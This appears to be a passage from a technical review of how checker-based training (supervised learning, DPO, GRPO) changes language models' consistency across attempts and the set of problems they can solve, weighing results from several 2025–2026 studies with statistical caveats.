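The training data came from a teacher model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, which usually made three attempts at each problem. Ganguly and colleagues sorted these attempts automatically. The 10,785 "gold" attempts ended properly with the right answer and contained a non-trivial program that used the problem's own content and got a verdict from Z3. Another 464 "silver" attempts had the right answer but weak programs, and 2,995 failed the checks in other ways. The researchers first trained the student models on the gold attempts with supervised learning, then ran one stage of DPO, which favoured a gold attempt over a silver or failed one at the same problem.

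This experiment used one round of preference training on a teacher's outputs, not repeated rounds on the model's own. Some of the gain may therefore come from imitating the teacher, which a model trained only on its own outputs cannot do.

### Results over four attempts

Ganguly and colleagues ran every model four times on each of 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks.

| Model | Stage | Average accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
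|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Initial model | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% |
| 4B | Supervised training | 96.0% | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| 4B | Then DPO | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% |
| 9B | Initial model | 94.8% | 99.4% | 85.8% |
| 9B | Supervised training | 97.2% | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| 9B | Then DPO | 97.7% | 99.8% | 93.4% |
| 27B | Initial model | 99.1% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| 27B | Supervised training | 98.9% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
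| 27B | Then DPO | 99.5% | 100.0% | 98.6% |

The 4B model's pass^4 rose by almost 28 points, while its pass@4 had little room to grow. Many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, which inflates pass@4 because random guessing among four options is right at least once in four attempts 68% of the time.

The large rise in pass^4 is roughly what you would expect from the higher average accuracy. The 4B model's error rate on a single attempt fell from 14.4% to 3.0%. If every problem had the same pass rate, that change alone would raise pass^4 from 54% to 89%. So the figures aren't evidence of a separate gain in consistency, but they show how much a modest rise in accuracy can matter to someone who needs every attempt to succeed.

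Most of the improvement came from problems that the initial model solved only some of the time. It solved 2,379 problems on one to three of four attempts, and the DPO model solved 86.7% of these on all four. The initial model solved another 4,660 problems on all four attempts. The DPO model did the same for 96.5% of them and failed at least once on the remaining 160 or so.

Luck affects both percentages, because four attempts give only a rough estimate of a pass rate. The initial model averaged about 65% accuracy on the 2,379 problems. If its true pass rate were 65% on every problem, running it again would produce four correct answers on 18% of them, and on more if the rates varied. Luck therefore explains some of the conversions but probably far from all, and it may also explain some of the losses.

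The gains were largest on tasks with an explicit logical structure. On AR-LSAT, a set of analytical puzzles from law school admission tests, the 4B model's pass^4 rose from 3.5% to 56.0%. The teacher had solved 48.4% of the AR-LSAT training problems on all three attempts. The two figures come from different sets of problems, but they suggest that a student can become more consistent than its teacher, since supervised training uses only the teacher's successful attempts.

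Most of the training problems came from three of the test benchmarks: AR-LSAT, FOLIO and ZebraLogic. Ganguly and colleagues state that they removed duplicates and that no training problem appears in the test, but they don't explain how they checked for matches. The three benchmarks contribute 600 of the 7,254 test problems, so even a rise from 0% to 100% on all three would add only 8.3 points to the overall pass^4. Familiarity with these benchmarks therefore cannot explain most of the gain.

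Some of the improvement comes from the model using the solver's language more correctly. Training reduced the share of the 4B model's Z3 calls that ended in an error from 41.3% to 19.0%. On one problem, the untrained model used all ten of its turns on faulty programs and never gave an answer.

### Did the preference stage help?

Supervised training supplied 25 of the 4B model's 28-point gain in pass^4, and DPO added the rest. For the 27B model, supervised training slightly lowered pass^4, and DPO then raised it by 1.5 points.

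A DPO stage also adds training, so Ganguly and colleagues compared it with other uses of the data. They tested variants of the 4B model on 1,000 problems from five hard benchmarks not used for training.

| Training | Average accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on gold attempts | 58.5% | 71.5% | 40.9% |
| Then DPO | 60.3% | 71.8% | 43.9% |
| Then more supervised training | 59.1% | 70.0% | 44.0% |
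| DPO with three preference levels | 58.6% | 69.9% | 41.9% |
| Supervised training without the program-quality checks | 58.3% | 71.2% | 40.3% |
| Supervised training on final answers only | 40.7% | 65.4% | 12.6% |

These scores are much lower than the main results, which imply a pass^4 of at least 55% for the DPO model on the same five benchmarks. The two experiments must have used different problems or settings, so only comparisons within this table are safe.

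Extra supervised training with the same amount of computation as DPO matched DPO on pass^4, so this experiment provides no evidence that contrasting good attempts with bad ones improves consistency more than more training on the good ones does. DPO scored slightly higher on average accuracy and pass@4, but each figure has a standard error of around 1.5 points, so the differences are hard to interpret.

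Rejected outputs helped much more in Pang and colleagues' first round on GSM8K, possibly because they were the model's own mistakes. The rejected outputs in *Sequent-Prover* were the teacher's mistakes, which the student may rarely make.

The three-level variant, which ranked gold attempts above silver and silver above rejected, did worse than ordinary DPO on every measure. This was a weak test of graded preferences, though, because silver attempts made up only 3% of the data.

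Dropping the checks on program quality barely changed pass^4. Training on final answers alone reduced it to 12.6%, so the model needed the worked attempts.

### Training compared with extra sampling

A developer could draw more samples from the model instead of training it. Ganguly and colleagues compared the two approaches on 180 held-out problems from six benchmarks. In the table, K is the number of samples per problem, and self-refinement means asking the model to review and revise its own work.

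| 4B model | K | pass@K | pass^K | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1 | 65.7% | 65.7% | 27,700 |
| Initial | 4 | 84.8% | 39.5% | 110,900 |
| Initial | 16 | 91.1% | 13.9% | 443,700 |
| Initial, with self-refinement | 4 | 92.8% | 57.2% | 219,500 |
| Trained | 1 | 86.9% | 86.9% | 16,700 |
| Trained | 4 | 94.8% | 74.3% | 66,900 |
| Trained | 16 | 96.7% | 57.2% | 267,500 |

Training raised pass^4 from 39.5% to 74.3% and pass^16 from 13.9% to 57.2%. The trained model still failed at least once in 16 attempts on 43% of the problems. A fair comparison keeps K fixed because pass^K can only fall as K grows. For the same reason, the initial model's drop from 65.7% to 13.9% does not mean that extra sampling made it less reliable.

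Somebody who needs one dependable answer can also take a majority vote over several samples, which narrows the gap between the initial and trained models. The initial model's vote over 16 samples was about as accurate as the trained model's vote over four, but used 6.6 times as many tokens. For this user, training mainly reduces the number of tokens needed to get a reliable answer.

### Other systems trained with checkers

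A checker can also test whether an answer's reasoning is sound. In *VERICOT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate each step of a written argument into logic, then used Z3 to test whether the step follows from the premises and earlier steps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on arguments that passed, then ran one DPO stage on pairs of passing and failing arguments.

During the DPO stage, the share of arguments that passed the checker rose from 23.2% to 27.8% on ProofWriter, a logic benchmark, and from 22.9% to 26.8% on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Final-answer accuracy hardly changed, going from 51.1% to 51.8% on ProofWriter and from 79.7% to 79.4% on BioASQ. The pass rates measure the soundness of single arguments, not consistency across attempts. The same checker labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the model may partly have learned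 to write arguments that translate easily into logic.

Li and colleagues used GRPO, which trains a model on its own outputs, to train Qwen3.8-27B on their business environment. Average accuracy rose from 51.70% to 60.78%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* compares the model before and after this training and finds no significant difference in pass@5 or pass@20, but higher estimates of pass^5 and pass^20. Like Chaudhry's GRPO models, this one seems to have improved mainly on tasks it could already solve.

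The improvement was uneven. Over 20 attempts per task, 291 of the 507 tasks had a higher pass rate after training, 126 had a lower one and 90 stayed the same. Many of these changes are small enough to be chance, but 164 tasks changed in either direction by more than their 95% margin of error, and chance alone should produce only about 25.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some losses. In its mathematical model, training shifts probability between solution strategies that many inputs share. If one strategy works for some inputs and a second works for others, favouring the first lowers success on the inputs that need the second. The paper proves that once strategies specialise in this way, every update that raises average accuracy lowers the success rate on at least one input.

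Some gains on single attempts come from finishing within the token limit, since an answer that runs past it counts as wrong. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released reinforcement learning models with the models they started from, and separated gains from finishing more often from gains in the accuracy of finished answers. On physics problems, tested at the token limit used in training, the share from each depended on how often the starting model had run out of tokens.

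| Starting models | Gain from finishing | Gain from accuracy once finished |
|---|---|---|
| Four that often ran out of tokens | 7.8 points | 0.2 points |
| Sixteen that rarely did | 0.2 points | 3.2 points |

Yang calls the second component reliability, but it is an average rather than a measure like pass^k. It rose in all sixteen models in the second row. These models were trained mostly on mathematics, so the gain carried over to another subject.

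Yang also examined what the trained models did better, using physics problems that the starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts. Language models compared right and wrong solutions and identified 26 steps that accounted for the difference. All 26 also appeared in the starting model's other attempts. In 17 cases, the starting model even stated the step in its wrong solutions but did not follow it through. Training had made the models better at using steps that the starting model could already produce.

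### Reworded inputs and long tasks

Pass^k repeats an input word for word, so a model could score 100% on pass^4 for one wording and still fail on another. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* cites Rabanser and colleagues, who treat consistency and robustness as separate parts of reliability and find that more capable agents are not always correspondingly more reliable.

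*Sequent-Prover*'s gains extended well beyond the kinds of problem used in training. On three spatial reasoning benchmarks, for example, the 4B model's pass^4 rose from 37.2% to 70.8%. That is evidence of transfer between tasks, but it doesn't test whether the model still answers correctly when a question is reworded. A direct test would word each question in several ways and count it as solved only if the model answers every version correctly.

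Long tasks require much greater reliability at each step. If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability q, the pass rate is q^n. Raising q from 95% to 99% lifts the pass rate of a five-step task from 77% to 95%, and that of a 50-step task from 8% to 61%. The longer task gains more, but its pass^4 is still only 13%. This calculation ignores that real agents can sometimes correct their mistakes, though they often don't. Across the 14 models whose failures Li and colleagues classified, an average of 80% of failed attempts involved problems such as not recovering from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup.

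Li and colleagues' GRPO run provides some evidence over a narrow range of lengths. Training raised accuracy by 3.9 points on retail tasks, which took 4.4 actions on average, and by 9.3 points on travel bookings, which averaged 8.8. The gains did not shrink on the longer tasks, but length was not the only difference, because the model started with higher accuracy on retail.

Training can also make a model less reliable under a tight token limit, because reinforcement learning often lengthens its reasoning. Yang found that Qwen2.5-7B finished 98% of its answers within about 2,000 tokens, while Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a model trained from it with reinforcement learning, finished 65%. Developers therefore need to measure reliability at the token limit they will use.

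## Does the trained model solve inputs that the initial model could not?

Training can make a model far more reliable without enlarging the set of inputs it can solve. To test whether that set grows, an experimenter must first show that the initial model could not solve a given input, and a few failed attempts are weak evidence of that.

### How many failures make an input unsolved

The usual 95% upper bound on an input's pass rate, u, is the rate at which n independent samples would all fail only 5% of the time:

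(1 − u)^n = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

A model that has failed an input four times might still solve it half the time. The bound applies to a single input chosen in advance, but in a large benchmark, some inputs with pass rates above it will fail every time by chance. Their share of the unsolved group depends on how many such inputs the benchmark contains.

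No number of samples can establish a pass rate of exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every token some probability, so every output of permitted length, including the correct ones, has some chance of appearing. By the strictest definition, used in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a capability is new only if the initial model cannot solve the problem at any sampling budget. If that model samples from its full distribution, almost no problem would meet this condition. Many experiments discard the least likely tokens at each step, which makes some outputs impossible, but then whether a capability counts as new depends on the sampling settings.

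For the same reason, the column of zeros in the earlier odds calculation is an idealisation. An experiment can only show that the initial model never solved an input in a large, stated number of samples, and that the trained model solved it within the same number. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses this test.

### Why unsolved inputs improve without training

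Suppose a model has a pass rate of 30% on each of 1,000 inputs. If it attempts each input four times, it will fail every time on about 240 of them. If it then makes four new attempts at each of those 240, it will solve about 182 at least once, without any training. This is regression to the mean. Inputs selected because the model failed on them include many where it was just unlucky, and it tends to do better on those when it tries again.

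The same process creates apparent losses. Of the 760 inputs that the model solved the first time, it will fail to solve about 182 in four fresh attempts. An unchanged model therefore gains and loses the same number of inputs on average. Yang uses this symmetry in *What Outcome RL Buys*, treating the number of problems that only the initial model solves as a control for sampling noise.

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly and colleagues' initial 4B model failed all four attempts on 215 of 7,254 problems. After supervised training and DPO, the model solved 206 of those 215 (95.8%) at least once. Judging from the overall counts, it also failed every attempt on about seven problems that the initial model had solved. Chance alone would make the gains and losses roughly equal, so most of this improvement is real.

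The initial model's scores give a second estimate of how much luck contributed. When the model failed a problem three times, its fourth attempt succeeded about 20% of the time. Further attempts should do no better on average, because the easier problems tend to be solved first. Four fresh attempts would therefore have solved at most about 60% of the 215 problems. The true figure is probably lower. On the 180 problems that Ganguly and colleagues used to test extra sampling, the initial model's pass@4 of 84.8% and pass@8 of 88.7% imply that four more attempts solve about 26% of the problems left unsolved after the first four.

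None of this shows that the 215 problems were beyond the initial model. A model with a 20% pass rate on a problem fails it four times in a row 41% of the time, and solving that problem more often after training would be a gain in reliability. Guessing on multiple-choice questions also inflates the result.

For a proper control, researchers would draw several hundred samples per problem from the initial model and keep only the problems with no correct sample. Both models would then make fresh attempts at those problems, and the researchers would compare the pass rates with the rate expected from guessing. Even a clear gain would not show whether a model can learn to solve such problems from its own solutions, because this model learned from a teacher's.

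### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the comparison with many more samples, but for reinforcement learning with checker scores rather than preference losses. In mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, each against a version that another group had trained using GRPO and a reward for correct answers. They drew 128 or 1,024 samples per problem on six benchmarks. They also tested programming models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that answers geometry questions about images.

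The trained models did better with one attempt, but the initial models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the initial 32B model scored about nine points higher than the trained one with 128 attempts.

The two curves can cross because training raises the pass rate on some inputs and lowers it on others. Suppose a model starts with a 5% pass rate on each of two inputs, and training raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, while pass@128 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

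Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. They tested it on those problems, 821 other Omni-MATH problems, and MATH500.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
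| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

By step 450, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems had more than quadrupled, but the model solved about 58 fewer of them than the initial model did when each had 256 attempts per problem. Coverage declined gradually. At step 150, it had barely changed on the Omni-MATH problems and had risen by a point on MATH500.

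Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. The trained models' pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the initial model, and all six scored slightly higher than the initial model on MATH500. The paper's claim that initial models consistently do better at large k is therefore too strong. There is better evidence that training failed to expand coverage than that it always shrinks it, and coverage seems to shrink more with longer training.

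Lower variety in the trained model's outputs explains only part of its loss in coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the initial model's, its coverage improved slightly but remained below the initial model's.

The lists of solved problems show the same pattern on a small scale. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the initial 7B model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the initial model had also solved. In one batch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one problem that the initial model had not, but failed to solve four that the initial model had.

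#### Whether the solutions were already there

Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the initial model's distribution. Their main evidence is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Lower perplexity means that a text is more predictable to the model. They generated 16 solutions to each of two AIME problems with both models, then measured the perplexity of every solution under the initial model. The trained model's solutions had perplexities similar to those of the initial model's more predictable solutions.

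This is weak evidence about unsolved inputs because it covers only two problems, and an average over tokens can obscure a few decisive steps. For example, a 1,000-token solution might contain ten tokens that are each 100 times less likely under the initial model than the ones it would normally write. Those tokens raise the solution's perplexity by less than 5%, but they reduce the probability of producing the whole solution by a factor of 10^20. The direct counts of solved problems are more informative.

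#### Learning from a stronger model

The result was different when the training data came from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had distilled, meaning trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's coverage was well above the initial model's at every number of attempts, while the version trained by reinforcement learning had no lasting lead.

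The source of the solutions could explain this contrast. A teacher can supply a correct solution to a problem that the student always fails, whereas a checker can only select among the student's own attempts. But the comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the two models were also trained on different amounts and kinds of data.

### Questions gained and lost

Total coverage can stay the same while the solved questions change, so Wu and colleagues compared the two models' results question by question. They drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per mathematics question for most models and 1,024 or 2,048 per question for most other subjects, which included science, programming and factual knowledge. They counted a question as "gained" if only the trained model found a correct answer, and "lost" if only the initial model did.

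| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (256 samples) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
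| OVR-7B (questions with images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Losses exceed gains in every row. An unchanged model would be equally likely to gain or lose a question, so chance could explain the small differences for Phi-4, OLMo and OVR, but it can't plausibly explain 48 gains against 175 losses. Training made some questions harder to solve for at least the ProRL and Skywork models, even with thousands of attempts.

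The ratio of losses to gains exaggerates how one-sided the change was. Before the second ProRL run, the initial model solved 2,563 questions and failed 841, so there were three times as many questions to lose as to gain. After training, the model failed 6.8% of the questions it had solved before and solved 5.7% of those it had failed. Also, about 330 of the 841 were factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, where better reasoning can't help much if the model doesn't know the answer.

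Most of these initial models had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which left less for reinforcement learning to add. The 1.5B model solved 91% of the mathematics questions at least once before ProRL training.

Wu and colleagues also compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset. They tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks, with 256 attempts per question. After supervised training on worked solutions, the model solved 97 questions that the initial model had not, and failed 46 that the initial model had solved. After reinforcement learning with DAPO, it gained 45 questions and lost 110. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored higher with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but the supervised model scored higher with 256 (66.9% to 55.2%). The initial model could therefore learn from this dataset to solve more questions, but pass/fail scores on its own outputs were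 a poor way to teach it.

### Do lucky answers hide the gains?

An answer matcher doesn't check the working, so lucky answers matter more as the number of attempts grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would be right once in a thousand attempts on average, and would have a 64% chance of at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that initial models appear to catch up with trained ones because of correct answers reached through incorrect reasoning. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning written before the answer) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning.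 There were too many solutions for people to check, so an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each one several times.

On ordinary pass@K, the initial model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result is more persuasive because the competition took place after the initial model's training data ended. The trained model had little or no lasting advantage on MATH500 and AMC23, where the initial model quickly found sound solutions, and none on Minerva.

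If the judge's verdicts are correct, the trained model can produce sound solutions to some problems for which the initial model produced none in 1,024 attempts, which would be an expansion in the practical sense. However, Wen, Liu and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so the judge could reject valid but terse reasoning from the initial model, which may skip steps because nobody has trained it to write full solutions. They did check some difficult cases by hand, and the trained model kept its lead when they required all of the judge's verdicts to be favourable.

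Lucky answers cannot account for all of the earlier findings. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing on programming problems, where guessing a program that passes every test is very unlikely. The curves also still crossed after they removed AIME 2024 problems that a 7B model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems, the initial model got seven right at least once. They read those solutions and found sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge clearly, compared with four of six for the trained model. The sample is tiny, but the initial model's rare successes in it were not mostly luck.

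Wen, Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability a, flawed reasoning does so with a lower probability b, and a share c of the outputs reason soundly. The average score is then ca + (1 − c)b, and in a large group, the average GRPO advantage of a sound solution is

(1 − c)(a − b) / (standard deviation of the scores),

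which is positive. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, even though the checker never reads it. But the proof assumes that the scores differ, so it doesn't apply to an input whose outputs all fail.

Their training run offers some evidence on such inputs. They tracked training questions that Qwen2.5-32B had failed 64 times in a row. Correct answers to these questions became steadily more common as training continued, though more slowly than on the other questions. Regression to the mean would not explain this continuing rise, because it would produce a single jump when the researchers first resampled the questions. However, 64 failures are compatible with a pass rate of up to 4.6%, which is high enough for occasional successes during training. The rate of correct answers also rose faster than the share of those answers with sound reasoning, so some of the gain may come from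 the model learning the answers to particular questions.

### Longer training on weaker starting points

Another reply is that most experiments stop too early and concentrate on mathematics, which the initial models already know well. This argument motivated ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), an Nvidia project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on several kinds of problem. It used GRPO with dynamic sampling and periodically reset the reference model, much as each round of iterated DPO does. ProRL reports that long training expands what the model can solve, most of all on tasks where it was initially weak. It also acknowledges some loss of pass@k, as Wen, Liu and colleagues note.

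Wu and colleagues, four of whom co-wrote ProRL, tested this claim on puzzles from Reasoning Gym, which had also supplied some of ProRL's training data. They focused on tasks that ProRL's developers had described as hard for the initial model. The table shows four of the fifteen tasks, with coverage at one attempt and at the largest number of attempts they report.

| Task | Initial, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest number of attempts | Initial | ProRL |
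|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18.0% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Colouring a 20-point graph | 0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Planning box movements | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Counting animals' legs | 4.0% | 28.0% | 1,024 | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Both models eventually solved every problem on nine of the fifteen tasks. ProRL stayed ahead on three, including graph colouring and box planning, and the initial model overtook it on the other three. Testing with few attempts can understate what the initial model can solve. On the dice probability task, it solved none of the problems in four attempts, 36% in 256, and all of them in 8,192.

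The checker also rejected some of the initial model's correct fractions, digit sequences and plans because of their format. Wu and colleagues therefore clarified the prompts and accepted more answer formats, which makes their comparison fairer than one that uses the original checker. ProRL still leads on graph colouring and box planning, and this lead cannot come entirely from the formatting problems that Wu and colleagues fixed.

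The initial model's eventual success on the dice and graph colouring problems is less certain than the table suggests, because some of the later samples may have come from different settings or had their answers processed differently. On the dice problems, samples 513 to 2,048 solved only 15% of the problems still unsolved, but the next 2,048 solved 70% of the remainder. Independent samples from a fixed model should become less productive as the easier problems drop out. The initial model's curve for graph colouring has a similar late jump.

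On graph colouring, the initial model solved 41% of the problems in 1,024 attempts, and the trained model solved 88% in one. This is more than a small gain in efficiency, because someone limited to a few dozen attempts could not solve most of these problems with the initial model but can routinely solve them with the trained one. Yet the initial model's rare successes suggest that training raised the probability of solutions it could already produce.

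The clearest gain comes from a larger model and a different task. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to translate descriptions of what a program should do into formal specifications, first with supervised learning and then with reinforcement learning. It compared the two stages on about 300 problems, with up to 256 samples per problem. The supervised model solved 85.7% and the reinforcement learning model 96.3%. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 33 problems that it had not solved before and failed on one that it had.

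Sampling noise cannot explain a ratio of 33 to one. The reinforcement learning model also solved more problems in eight attempts (88.2%) than the supervised model did in 256. But a model that fails a problem 256 times could still have a pass rate of up to 1.2% on it, and the supervised model was still finding new solutions when sampling stopped. Between 128 and 256 attempts, the gap between the two models narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 points, partly because the stronger model had few problems left to solve. Several thousand attempts per problem could show whether the supervised model would catch up.

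*AuXSpec* shows that reinforcement learning can raise coverage at a few hundred samples, but not that the earlier model could never have produced the 33 new solutions. In Chaudhry's results, by contrast, coverage at 64 samples fell from 98.0% before GRPO to between 95.7% and 96.7% after, though the initial model had almost no room to improve.

### How far the results reach

The models in these comparisons have between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and most have open weights. They were usually trained on pass/fail scores. Partial credit, hints and worked solutions can provide a training signal even when every output fails, so they need separate tests.

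None of the large-sample comparisons used iterated preference training on a model's own outputs. Iterated DPO probably behaves similarly, since it also depends on correct outputs that the model produces. But any loss in coverage could be larger or smaller, because DPO weights outputs differently and usually refreshes them less often.

These experiments also don't answer the question for frontier models. Frontier systems solved long-open mathematical problems in 2026, which shows that their full training and search procedures can reach results that people had not found, but not which stage of training made those results possible. A larger initial model may produce a correct step often enough for a checker to reward it, and a frontier developer may also use better data, better tools and far more attempts. To separate these causes, researchers would need to sample the checkpoint from just before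 checker-scored training thousands of times, on problems newer than its training data and with the same tools and token limit as the final model.

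## Can training on solvable inputs carry over to unsolved ones?

An all-fail input produces no training signal of its own. But the model uses the same parameters for every input, so training on inputs it sometimes solves can raise its pass rate on an all-fail input, perhaps enough that some outputs pass while others fail and the input contributes to training directly.

Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each step right with probability 0.3, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. The model succeeds about 6 times in a million, so groups of eight outputs almost never contain a success. On a two-step task that uses the same skills, it succeeds 9% of the time, and just over half of the groups contain both successes and failures. If training on the short task makes the model better at the individual steps, its success rate on the long task rises too.

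| Success per step | Two-step pass rate | Ten-step pass rate | Mixed groups of eight, ten-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.0006% | 0.005% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 11% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 35% | 97% |

At a success rate of 0.8 per step, 97% of the two-step groups are still mixed, so for a while the model learns from both tasks at once. The calculation assumes that the long task needs only the skills that the short one teaches. If it also needs a plan or a fact that the short task never uses, more reliable steps will not be enough.

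Transfer can take three forms. The model may start to solve a training input it previously failed, and can then train on it. It may improve on new inputs of a kind it trained on, or on inputs harder than any in its training set. Only the last form shows that training on easier inputs was enough, because in the other two the model may also have learned from the hard training inputs once it began to solve them.

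### A graph search that the model never solved

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find paths through star-shaped graphs, in which several branches run outwards from a central point. The input lists which points are connected, and the model must write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The checker compares that path with the true one.

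Four reinforcement learning methods never earned a reward on graphs with ten branches and ten-point paths. One was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Another trained the model to succeed at least once in several attempts, which should encourage variety. The other two, VinePPO and Progress Rewards, score intermediate steps by completing the solution several times from each point, so all steps get the same value when every completion fails. All four methods worked on graphs with three branches and three-point paths, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training.

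Prakash and Buvanesh then kept Dr. GRPO and changed only the data, mixing hard and easier graphs in equal proportions.

| Easier graphs added | Did the model learn the hard graphs? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Two branches, five-point paths | No |
| Five branches, two-point paths | No |
| Five branches, five-point paths | Yes |
| All three easier kinds | Yes |

In the two mixtures that failed, the average reward levelled off near 0.5, which is what a model earns by solving every easy graph and no hard one. With two-branch graphs, the model learned to try only two branches before answering. With two-point paths, the endpoint is next to the centre, so the model could read the answer from the list and never had to follow a branch and turn back. Graphs with five branches and five-point paths require the model to search across branches and return from dead ends, as the hard graphs do.

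In the last row of the table, training on every available difficulty worked, even though two of the three easier kinds did not help when used alone. This is useful in practice because a trainer often cannot tell in advance which difficulty will teach the right skill.

In two further runs, a model trained only on the easier graphs, with five branches and five-point paths, solved about 65% of the hard graphs, and one trained on an equal mixture of easier and hard graphs solved about 85%. Most of the improvement therefore came from transfer from the easier graphs, and training directly on the hard graphs added about 20 percentage points.

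This evidence comes from one small model and one artificial task. The initial pass rate on the hard graphs may also have been tiny rather than zero.

### How large a gap training can cross

The size of the gap between easy and hard inputs also matters. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train models to multiply two numbers of equal length. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it trained on three- or four-digit numbers alone. With five-digit numbers alone, its accuracy stayed at zero for 1,000 steps. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned from four-, five- or six-digit numbers alone, and its gains extended to numbers of up to nine digits.

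Huang and colleagues also trained on mixtures of lengths. When the lengths were close together, such as every length from three to nine digits, the model learned them in order and made some progress on the longest. When they were far apart, such as three, six and nine digits, progress on the next length stalled for a long time and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero. Too little practice on the longest problems cannot explain this, because nine-digit numbers made up a third of the widely spaced mixture and only a seventh of the closely spaced one. However, they tested each length on 200 problems with one answer per problem, so zero accuracy does not rule out rare successes.

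Their theory explains the pattern with a simpler task. The input lists L operations, the model applies them in turn to a starting state, and the checker looks only at the final state. The model is a transformer with a single attention layer that can already carry out any one operation. It has to learn which operation comes next. Let Δ be the probability it gives to the correct next state, minus the probability it gives to an unrelated one. The pass rate is then about Δ^L, plus a small chance of guessing correctly, and the training signal is proportional to

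Δ^L · (1 − Δ).

The factor Δ^L keeps the signal from a long task negligible until the model gets nearly every step right, while 1 − Δ shrinks as the model has fewer mistakes left to correct. For a given length, the product is largest at Δ = L/(L + 1), which is 0.67 for two steps, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. The model therefore learns the most from tasks of a given length when it solves between 37% and 44% of them, for any length of two or more steps.

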